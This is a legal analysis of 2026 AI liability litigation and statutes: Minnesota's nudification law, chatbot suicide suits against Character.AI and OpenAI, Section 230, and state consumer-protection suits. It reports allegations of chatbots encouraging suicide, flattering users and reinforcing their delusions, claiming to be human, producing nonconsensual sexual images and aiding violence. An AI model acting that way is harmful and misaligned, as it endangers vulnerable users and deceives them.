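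The scienter dispute therefore depends on the dispute over speech. Strict liability is ordinary for defective products, so if Grok Imagine is a product like a ladder, *Smith* does not apply. Tone (2026), of the free speech group FIRE, cites a case on that question, in which two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms that an encyclopedia had described as safe. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book as a defective product because doing so would endanger the exchange of ideas. But in the same opinion the court accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, and suggested that software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do might be a product too. An image generator resembles both the book and the chart in some ways, and no appeals court is known to have decided which resemblance matters more.

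### Laws that require knowledge

California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, bases liability on fault. People could already be sued for making or sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, and the law extended that right to sue to cover anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids that conduct. A firm that supplies services to a deepfake pornography site is presumed liable if it continues to do so for 30 days after receiving evidence of what the site does. The statute defines such a site by its primary purpose, so a general assistant would not normally be one.

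Under that model a plaintiff would have to prove something about the developer's conduct. A company that left its image editor unchanged after weeks of public complaints might well be reckless, while a company whose filter failed once against a new trick would probably not be. The drawback is that victims would need evidence from inside the company, and they usually have to go to court to get it.

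On August 18 the US Justice Department made a similar comparison in Minnesota in a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view without joining the case. It took no side on the injunction, but it argued that federal law is better drafted because it requires knowledge, applies to adults only when they have not consented, and exempts matters of public concern. It gave the example of an AI picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which federal law would permit and HF 1606 might not. The department also cited President Trump's orders favoring one national standard over "50 discordant state ones".

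### The rulings so far

No judge has yet decided whether HF 1606 is constitutional. The rulings so far cover only whether Minnesota may enforce it in the meantime.

xAI asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency block lasting days or weeks, on July 29. Judge Donovan Frank (2026), in his *Order* of July 31, refused. The governor had signed the law on May 7, nearly three months earlier, and Frank took the delay as a sign that the harm was not immediate. He had asked the two sides to agree on a truce while he considered the matter, and they could not.

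The judge heard xAI's request for a preliminary injunction on August 19 and denied it on September 4. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026), he ruled that xAI had failed to show irreparable harm and didn't decide the First Amendment question. He again held the company's delay against it. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his reasoning that xAI would have acted sooner if it had really feared such harm. He added that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". xAI appealed the same day.

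On October 2 the Eighth Circuit granted xAI an injunction that Frank had refused to grant, lasting until the appeal ends. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

The order was somewhat surprising, because in February the same court had ruled against challengers to Minnesota's election law who had delayed. It had also reversed another injunction in 2026 because the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm from the free speech claim alone. The judges may have thought that xAI's three-month delay was excusable though Representative Franson's sixteen-month delay was not, that the penalties were frightening enough to count as harm, or that xAI would probably win. The court gave no reasons, so the order is poor evidence for any of these explanations, and it doesn't bind the judges who will hear the full appeal.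 They could also decide that appeal on delay and harm alone, as the court did in February, and leave the scienter question open.

As of early December 2026, no decision was known on the appeal or on the state's separate request that Frank dismiss the suit. The injunction probably doesn't block the law for everyone. xAI had asked Frank to stop enforcement against itself, so Ellison may still be able to enforce the law against OpenAI, Google or an undressing app. xAI sued only Ellison, and an order against an attorney general doesn't ordinarily stop private citizens from suing. A Minnesotan whose image Grok has nudified since August 1 could still try to bring a claim under the statute, and xAI would then have to raise its constitutional arguments as a defense.

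## Injury suits against AI companies and the Section 230 defense

Minnesota's nudification law gives the people depicted a right to sue, but most people who say an AI product injured them are suing under negligence and product liability, much older rules that every state has in some form. Parents whose son died after months of talking to a chatbot, for example, can sue under these rules without a chatbot statute. A state law on chatbots or deepfakes can still affect such a case, because a judge or jury may use it to assess the company's conduct.

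### Suing without an AI statute

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that the failure caused a real loss. In suicide cases, companies contest the duty because the law rarely makes one person responsible for another's decision to die. They also contest causation, for instance by pointing to the person's illness or an earlier suicide attempt.

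In most states, a plaintiff can win a design defect claim without proving that the company was careless. California juries can find a design defective because ordinary users would have expected it to be safer, or because its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the risk-benefit test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must show that the benefits outweigh the risks. The jury considers whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. Many other states put the burden on the plaintiff, who must propose a reasonable alternative design. For a chatbot, the alternative might be an assistant that stops a role-play when the user mentions suicide.

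A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger that it knew or should have known about and that users wouldn't recognize. The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have changed what someone did.

Strict liability generally applies to products and not to services, so AI companies argue that they provide a service. If a court agrees, a family can still sue for negligence, but it must prove what the company did wrong.

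Evidence that a developer took care can defeat a negligence claim. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on a claim that ChatGPT had defamed a man by inventing accusations against him. Ryan, Baptista and Lee explain in *AI Litigation Roundup* (2026) that he couldn't prove negligence because OpenAI had taken steps to reduce false output. They consider the ruling narrow because the person who received the accusations knew they were false and never passed them on.

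### How a narrow statute enters the case

Suppose a 17-year-old Californian tells a general-purpose assistant over several weeks in 2026 that he wants to die. The developer has the protocol that SB 243 requires for referring such users to crisis services, but an update in March stops the protocol from working in conversations framed as fiction. The boy frames his conversations that way, so he never sees a referral, and he dies in April.

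The parents of a chatbot user who has died can sue under SB 243, California's companion chatbot law. They can also plead negligence per se, using the breach of a protective law to prove carelessness. In California the breach creates only a presumption of negligence, and the parents must show that it caused the death.

Legislators clearly wrote the protocol rule to keep chatbot users from killing themselves. The parents would have more trouble meeting the presumption's other requirements. The developer would deny that its assistant is a companion chatbot and argue that it had the protocol the law requires. The parents would reply that leaving a protocol broken for a month is not maintaining it. They would also need evidence that a referral would probably have made a difference. Even then, the developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible company trying to obey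 the law would do, such as testing each update on fictional conversations.

States differ on how much breaking a law proves in a negligence suit. In Massachusetts, it is only evidence of negligence, which a jury may weigh against the other evidence. In New York, breaking a state statute that imposes a specific duty is negligence in itself, while breaking a city ordinance is only evidence of negligence.

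Courts also disagree about whether a plaintiff suing for negligence can rely on a law that only officials may enforce. In suits over stolen customer data, some judges have let plaintiffs rely on the Federal Trade Commission Act and others have refused. The same question would arise under New York's Article 47, which only the attorney general can enforce. A judge might reason that legislators who withheld a private right of action didn't want people to enforce the law through negligence suits. The family could answer that it is suing for negligence and using the statute only as a standard for judging the company's care.

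If the boy had lived in Texas, which has no companion chatbot law, his parents could use SB 243 to show that a safer design was feasible, arguing that the developer already ran a referral system for Californians and could have run it in Texas at almost no extra cost. Courts usually exclude evidence of safety improvements made after an injury when a plaintiff offers it to prove fault, so that companies aren't discouraged from making them. That rule doesn't cover a safeguard that existed before the injury, and California's courts don't apply it to strict liability claims.

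The developer can use the statute too. If the protocol worked and the assistant displayed a crisis line every time but then went on discussing methods, the developer would argue that it had met the standard the legislature set. In most states, compliance is evidence of care but doesn't settle the matter, because a statute normally sets a minimum. SB 243 also states that its duties add to those under other laws.

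Colorado, Florida and Tennessee give compliance more weight. They presume that a product is not defective if it met the relevant government standards, though a plaintiff can rebut the presumption. Once Colorado's chatbot law takes effect in 2027, a developer that follows it may claim this presumption in a Colorado suit. The plaintiff would probably argue that a rule about crisis referrals isn't a standard for the design of the whole product.

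### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and mostly talked to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother's complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, quit his basketball team and wrote that he had fallen in love with one of the characters. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. He found it and exchanged a few last messages with the character, which urged him to "come home". He then killed himself.

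His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of the claims go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Like the judge in *Lovo*, she took the allegations as true, so she made no finding about what caused the boy's death.

Courts generally don't apply product liability to ideas, words and images, and Conway agreed that Garcia couldn't bring such claims over what the characters expressed. But Garcia had also complained that the app didn't check ages, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters that stammered and insisted they were human. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from design choices like these. The distinction is useful to plaintiffs, but it may be hard to apply at trial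 because a character's claim to be human is both a design choice and something the character expresses.

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment barred the whole case. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that point that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but she found that it hadn't explained why the comparison held. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubts in *Moody* about whether a company makes an expressive choice when it hands a decision to a language model.

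Judge Conway didn't hold that chatbot output is unprotected, so a later judge with better briefs could find that it is speech without contradicting her. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* calls her analysis cursory and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

Conway's ruling on Google matters more to frontier developers that supply models to other companies. Most chatbot statutes impose no duty on suppliers, but product liability law can make a component's manufacturer liable for injuries from the finished product. The manufacturer can be liable if the component itself was defective, or if it took a substantial part in building the component into a product that became defective as a result. Garcia alleged that Google originally built the underlying model and that the app needed Google's cloud computing and specialized chips to run. Conway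 found these allegations sufficient. She wrote that it would not have been enough for Character Technologies merely to have used technology similar to what Google had made public.

Conway also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted the wrong. That claim requires actual knowledge, and Garcia relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of its own model. Frontier developers routinely publish similar research about their own models. Google could have defended itself more easily if it had sold the same service to everybody, because Conway contrasted its tailored help with Twitter's platform, which was open to all. Selling access to a model online to any customer would seem closer to Twitter's case. Google's spokesperson denied that the company had created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit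 Over Teen's Suicide*.

The negligence per se claim, the one that relied most on a narrow statute, also survived. Garcia based it on a Florida criminal law against simulating sexual activity live online when the viewer is under 16, citing messages in which characters described kissing her son and moaning. Conway let the claim proceed because neither side had properly argued whether those messages counted as simulated sexual activity, so the ruling gives little guidance on how far such a law applies to chatbots.

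Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no appeals court will review Conway's order.

### The suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26, 2025. They allege that ChatGPT became their son's "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from people he loved. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the suit as the first of its kind against the company. MLex's *OpenAI* lists claims of strict liability and negligence over ChatGPT's design and lack of warnings, along with wrongful death and unfair competition. The parents later alleged intentional misconduct and requested punitive damages, according to Ryan and colleagues.

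Other families and users also sued, and in November 2025 lawyers asked California's courts to group the cases. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for 12 suits in early February 2026 (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). One San Francisco judge, now Ethan Schulman, manages the suits together, but each plaintiff must still prove their own case. There were about two dozen suits by July, when plaintiffs' lawyers predicted 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By December 1 there were 33.

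Some of the cases involve adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the eight that the lawyers' motion described. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Chatbot rules that protect only minors would not have covered the three adults who died.

Four of the eight suits plead negligence per se based on Section 401(a) of the California Penal Code, which makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. One of the four also cites the state's manslaughter law, and none relies on a chatbot law. Proving that anyone acted deliberately will be difficult. OpenAI can argue that no employee knew of the conversations, and the families will presumably argue that the company released the model knowing what it might do.

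SB 243's protocol rule would be much easier to borrow because it doesn't depend on intent. But every injury described in the November 2025 motion occurred before the law took effect.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who lived in Lebanon, died in April 2026, when SB 243 was in force. His family would still struggle to rely on it, because it defines an operator by reference to users in California. They allege that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical conversations, kept talking after he asked whether he should kill himself, and agreed to schedule posts that would appear after his death (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). Tech Justice Law (2026), which filed the suit, lists claims for product liability, negligence, wrongful death and encouragement of suicide in that case and two others, but mentions no chatbot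 statute.

OpenAI argues that strict liability does not apply to ChatGPT because it is a service. As of early December 2026, no ruling on that question was known. Ryan and colleagues had expected decisive rulings in chatbot cases late in the year.

A federal judge might answer that question first. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg declined to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI* while the state cases continue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The federal case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to his death, and a state case is about whether it contributed to hers. Both include strict liability and negligence claims.

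Some plaintiffs never used the chatbot. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. Her claims include negligent entrustment, according to Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). That rule makes a person liable for lending a car to a known drunk driver, for example. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspended the man's account the day before she sued, and that in April a judge temporarily ordered the company to keep it blocked.

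In Florida, the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Companion chatbot laws would be little help to her, since they protect chatbot users, not their victims.

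### The suits against xAI

Ashley St. Clair, a writer and commentator, sued xAI in New York in January 2026, alleging that Grok altered photographs of her into sexually explicit and demeaning images at users' request. She did not sue the users. National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) lists claims for defective design, defective manufacture, failure to warn, negligence, public nuisance, deceptive business practices, infliction of emotional distress and violation of statutory privacy rights. Of these, the privacy claim is the closest to a claim under a deepfake statute.

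The manufacturing claim is unusual for software because it normally covers items that left the factory different from their design, such as a cracked bottle. Since xAI's own policies forbid nonconsensual nude images of real people, St. Clair could argue that an output breaking those policies is a faulty item. Her design claim faces a problem that Garcia's largely avoided, which is that her injury comes from the pictures themselves. Garcia could point to missing age checks and other features apart from the characters' words. St. Clair would have to argue that the defect was the lack of an adequate filter.

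xAI responded by suing St. Clair in Texas, where it said its terms of service required her to bring any case. Also in January, an unnamed woman filed a proposed class action, *Doe v. X.AI*, in federal court in California on behalf of people whose photographs Grok had allegedly sexualized.

Minnesota's HF 1606 would serve such plaintiffs far better than product liability law does, because they would only have to prove that the tool nudified an identifiable person. But it took effect in August 2026, after the images that led to the January suits were made.

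Congress could settle whether AI systems are products. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability rules to AI developers and let individuals and state attorneys general sue in federal court. It would also make companies that deploy the systems liable for injuries they cause by misusing them.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. An AI company therefore can't argue that the model produced the harmful words or picture without anyone at the company choosing them. The law isn't limited to one kind of output, so it covers developers of general-purpose models as well as startups that rent them.

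AB 316 creates no new claim, and a defendant can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another person was partly to blame. In the example of the broken crisis protocol, the developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously in not showing a referral, but it could try to show that no reasonable test would have caught the fault. AB 316 also doesn't remove the intent requirement in Section 401(a), so plaintiffs who rely on that crime still have to prove that a person or company acted deliberately.

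### Section 230 and a model's own words

According to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*, a company that invokes Section 230 must show that it provides an interactive computer service, that the claim would treat it as the "publisher or speaker" of information, and that "another information content provider" supplied that information. Chatbot companies have the most trouble with the last requirement.

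Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so the same content can have more than one provider. Eric Goldman's blog post *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) describes a ruling that the data company LiveRamp was a content provider of the dossiers on people that it offered for sale, because it helped create them.

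Courts can't apply "in part" too literally, since even a website that corrects a user's spelling contributes a little to the content. Many ask whether the service made a material contribution, meaning that it contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit applied this test to Roommates.com, which required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and matched them by their answers. The court held that Section 230 didn't protect the site from housing discrimination claims over those questions and the matching, but did protect it from claims over its open comment box, where users wrote what they liked.

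A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user has written the words that the family is suing over, which looks like a material contribution. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 doesn't apply "because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output". Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the 1996 law as a congressman, agrees that it wouldn't protect chatbots. At a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI can produce content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting", but neither his remark nor Cox's view is a ruling.

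AI companies have two main replies. One is that a model only rearranges text that other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this reply should fail when the false statement didn't exist before the chatbot produced it. It cites law professor Eugene Volokh, who observes that people also rearrange words they have encountered, and that this doesn't excuse them when they commit libel.

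The other reply is that the model is a neutral tool, because it handles every request the same way and the user decides what to ask for. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* similarly argues that Section 230 protects generative AI platforms. It cites *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court described Twitter's recommendation algorithm as passive and indifferent to content. The case gives only modest support, because the algorithm recommended videos that other people had made and the Court did not rely on Section 230 in its decision. In a follow-up, Crowell & Moring accepts that a platform can lose the protection.

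Collin Walke, a data privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts would extend Section 230 immunity as far as possible. He thought Senator Josh Hawley had anticipated this in proposing a bill to deny AI companies that immunity. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill. A court can infer little from its failure, since senators may have opposed it because they wanted AI companies to have immunity or because they thought the companies had none.

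*Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes two rulings by Judge Seeborg on March 24, 2026, that test the distinction between generating content and spreading it. Both concerned Facebook ads for "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap stock and then sell their own shares.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had used AI to write text and make images for scammers' ads. Judge Seeborg rejected the Section 230 defense at that stage. He wrote that the tool wouldn't have produced the false claims without the scammers' input, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had shown scammers' ads to more people. Seeborg dismissed that suit under Section 230 because the scammers alone had chosen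 the unlawful content.

Seeborg's reasoning in *Bouck* would apply even more easily to a chatbot, because Meta's advertisers wrote a draft, while a user who asks ChatGPT a question often supplies nothing that appears in the answer. The reasoning also fits Grok's image editing, since the user uploads the photograph and asks for the nudity, but Grok generates the part of the picture that makes it unlawful. Judge Mendez's decision that Section 230 protects X and Rumble from California's AB 2655 doesn't conflict with this, since users had made the videos in that case.

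Section 230 could still protect some of what an assistant displays. According to Goldman's blog, *Bouck* may apply only to new material, not to text that a model repeats word for word from a website or the user. An assistant that searches the web often quotes a page accurately and then draws a false conclusion from it in the same answer. Under that reading, the company would have a Section 230 defense for the quotation but not for the conclusion.

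Plaintiffs can also avoid the issue by suing over a product's design. A claim that ChatGPT should have checked a user's age, for example, doesn't depend on who wrote any particular message. Crowell & Moring reports that a Massachusetts court refused to apply Section 230 to claims that Instagram's design features harm children. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) notes that recent decisions suggest courts have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 at the motion-to-dismiss stage.

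The investors in *Bouck* overcame Meta's Section 230 defense but still lost. Meta then argued that if it had helped write the ads, the suit was about its own false statements to people buying stock, and a federal securities law bars state-law claims over such statements. Seeborg agreed and dismissed the case in June 2026. Another judge in the same court dismissed two similar suits on that ground in July.

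Families suing over a suicide don't face that securities law, but they have a similar problem under the First Amendment. Insisting that OpenAI wrote the messages makes it easier for OpenAI to call them its own speech. OpenAI has already raised a free speech defense in the Florida State University case, and the widow has replied that the First Amendment can't shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

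## Consumer-protection suits by state attorneys general

Unlike a family suing OpenAI, a state attorney general who sues under a consumer-protection statute usually doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT injured a particular person. Nine states brought suits of this kind against OpenAI between June and October 2026. Most of the statutes date from the 1960s and 1970s, when legislatures modeled them on the Federal Trade Commission's power to stop unfair and deceptive business practices, and they apply to sellers of almost anything.

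### What a state has to show

Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act is fairly typical, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI sets out its tests. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to that consumer's detriment. Because the test concerns a hypothetical reasonable consumer, the state can rely on proof that an advertisement is misleading, without finding anyone who believed it. Iowa's statute expressly applies whether or not the company misled or harmed anyone.

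A practice is unfair if it offends established public policy and is immoral, oppressive or substantially injurious to consumers. Some Florida courts instead consider whether the injury is substantial, whether consumers could reasonably have avoided it, and whether benefits outweigh it. For an unfairness claim, the state does need evidence of harm to consumers in general. It can combine surveys, experiments and a range of incidents, and it doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused any one death.

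A state that wants refunds for consumers must still show that they lost money. It doesn't have to show a loss to get civil penalties, because those punish the company rather than compensate anyone.

Florida's courts can impose up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. The maximum would be $200 million if a judge counted each of 20,000 children as a separate violation, but $1 million if the judge counted 100 misleading advertisements instead. Iowa allows up to $40,000 per violation, but repeating the same conduct to more than one person doesn't by itself create several violations. A false claim that a million Iowans saw might therefore count as only one violation.

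### Why the chatbot definitions don't matter

Florida's act covers anyone who provides "any good or service", by sale "or otherwise". It applies whether or not an assistant remembers its users or asks about their feelings, and even if the assistant is mainly for spreadsheets. The act probably covers OpenAI's free accounts too, and Florida argues that users' data counts as payment.

The act covers both products and services, so it also does not matter here which one ChatGPT is, though that is a major dispute in the injury suits. Florida calls ChatGPT a product in its strict liability claims and an online service in its claim about children's data.

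States have used the same laws against carmakers. Nebraska sued General Motors over the sale of driving data under the state's Consumer Protection Act and Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Mike Hilgers Files Lawsuit Against General Motors*. Nebraska later invoked both acts against OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General filed a *Petition* (2026) against General Motors in the same county court where Iowa sued OpenAI eight months later.

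A developer that only sells other businesses access to its model is less likely to face consumer-protection suits, because it says less to consumers and doesn't deal with them directly. Its public claims about safety could still lead to one.

### Florida's suit

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued Sam Altman personally, alleging that he chose which features ChatGPT would have and overruled staff who wanted more safety testing. Four of the ten counts rest on the state's consumer-protection act. The others are negligence, gross negligence, two strict liability claims, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, which covers harm to the health or comfort of a whole community.

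Florida calls some of OpenAI's statements false, including its assurance that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and its description of safety as core to its mission. Florida also objects to advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, and to Altman's line about having "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". To rebut the safety claims, it alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o one week of safety evaluation instead of months so that it could launch the model a day before Google's rival model. It also alleges that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI but delivered 1% to 2%.

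Courts tend to treat vague boasts as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on, and a line about the company's mission sounds like puffery. The assurance about teenagers is a much better target because it is more specific and OpenAI aimed it at parents. Florida also argues that ChatGPT falsely presents itself as human-like by saying "I" and using emotional language. That theory would apply to nearly every assistant on the market, and it is hard to say that somebody who knows she is talking to software has been deceived.

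The design claims concern several features:

- Memory, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and switched on by default.
- Sycophancy. Florida cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no. Users had shared those conversations publicly, so they may not be typical.
- Replies that suggest further things to talk about.
- Age checks, which Florida says the free version lacks entirely.
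- Parental controls, which OpenAI added in September 2025 and which work only if parent and child link their accounts.

Florida is seeking penalties, triple and punitive damages, and court orders. The most detailed order would stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without notifying their parents and getting verifiable consent. The others would forbid, in general terms, the practices alleged in the complaint. Attorney General James Uthmeier was more specific in public, saying OpenAI had to pay and change the program "to ensure there are parental controls", according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*.

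Florida borrows the consent rule from the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The state's consumer-protection act treats a breach of any law against unfair or deceptive practices as a breach of the act, so Florida can plead a COPPA violation as a state claim. Florida disclaims any federal claim, presumably to keep the case in state court. The Ninth Circuit held in 2023 that COPPA doesn't block state claims that match its requirements, but that ruling doesn't bind Florida's courts.

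An attorney general could cite a chatbot statute in a consumer-protection suit in the same way. Florida's complaint does not cite one, and Florida was not among the twelve states that had passed a companion chatbot law by September.

### The suits of October 14

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, Steven Blankinship, had recommended hiring an outside firm on a contingent fee, which gives the firm a share of what the state recovers.

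The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states regard OpenAI's nonprofit origins, its unmet promise of computing power for safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it gave its app as part of a façade. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping to plan violence. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

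The suits share a basis in consumer-fraud law, and some states add other claims. Montana added one under its privacy law. Nebraska added one under its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). Nebraska is therefore applying a narrow law on online services that children use to a general assistant, but it is not suing under its chatbot law.

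Iowa's suit includes a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which no companion chatbot law covers. In August, before the suit, the Iowa Attorney General led a coalition that told OpenAI to stop the tests behind a hacking incident until it could run them safely. The coalition said the company might have broken consumer-protection laws.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and pointed to its parental controls and break reminders. It had also launched ChatGPT for Teens in August. The company said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". This is a fair point, since an order against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI, whereas a statute would also cover Google and Anthropic.

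Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, who had recently told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits (Opsahl (2026), *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). The remark was politically unhelpful, but OpenAI would have to make roughly the same argument under the version of the unfairness test that weighs injury against benefits.

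Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska passed broad chatbot laws in 2026, but none had taken effect by October 14, so those states could not yet sue under them. None of the eight is known to have cited a chatbot law.

### The duties compared

Much of what Florida attacks is conduct that chatbot statutes already regulate elsewhere.

| Practice Florida attacks | Closest rule in a chatbot statute | How Florida's claim differs |
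|---|---|---|
| No age verification | California's SB 1119: determine each user's age or protect everyone as a child | Names no method |
| Children's use without parental consent | SB 1119: only a parent can loosen the default limits | Seeks a detailed order only on data from children under 13 |
| Features that encourage compulsive use | Washington's HB 2225: no excessive praise or discouraging breaks, for minors | Covers adults too |
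| Appearing to have human feelings | Notices that the chatbot is AI; SB 1119's rule against claiming consciousness to a child | Objects to the word "I" and to emotional language, for all users |
| Inadequate safety testing | SB 1119: child-safety risk assessments from July 2027 | Covers every kind of harm |
| Tips on self-harm | Crisis protocols in California, New York, Oregon and Washington | Requests no specific protocol |

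Florida's claims are broader and vaguer than the statutes. Washington's law requires the notice to appear every three hours, while Florida's consumer act doesn't define how much flattery is too much, so a company may find out only after a court has counted its violations. A settlement or a detailed injunction could clarify the limit, but only for OpenAI.

### The Meta cases as a model

In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta, alleging that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to hook children, told the public that the platforms were safe, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The suits against OpenAI make the same three accusations. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) linked that settlement to the new suits.

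States sued other companies on the same theory in between. Nebraska accused TikTok of calling itself "family-friendly" while being addictive (Nebraska Attorney General, *Attorney General Hilgers Files Landmark Lawsuit Against TikTok in Nebraska State Court*). Arkansas accused YouTube of deceiving parents about its safety (Arkansas Attorney General, *Attorney General Griffin Announces Lawsuit Against Google, YouTube, and Parent Company Alphabet*).

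The Meta litigation also gave states some idea of which claims survive. In October 2024 a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, held that Section 230 barred part of the states' case over addictive features but let them pursue the claim that Meta had misled the public. Section 230 protects companies from liability for other people's content, which doesn't include a company's statements about its own product. OpenAI has a weaker Section 230 defense than Meta even on the design claims, because ChatGPT writes its own replies.

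The states had better evidence against Meta, at least at the start, because a whistleblower, Frances Haugen, had leaked the company's internal research on teenagers in 2021. Florida's complaint against OpenAI relies heavily on news articles, academic studies and the private suits, so the state will need internal documents to show what OpenAI knew. The OpenAI coalition is also much smaller than the Meta one, and seven of its eight attorneys general are Republicans.

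### Character.AI's bankruptcy

On the same day as the eight suits, 40 attorneys general from both parties filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy. Several states had investigated the company after a 2024 wrongful death suit and identified potential consumer-protection and privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

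Character.AI's most valuable assets may include users' private conversations about their mental health and relationships, some with children. The attorneys general want privacy and safety protections in any sale and reserved the right to oppose one that lacks them. They noted that the company's restrictions on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could drop them.

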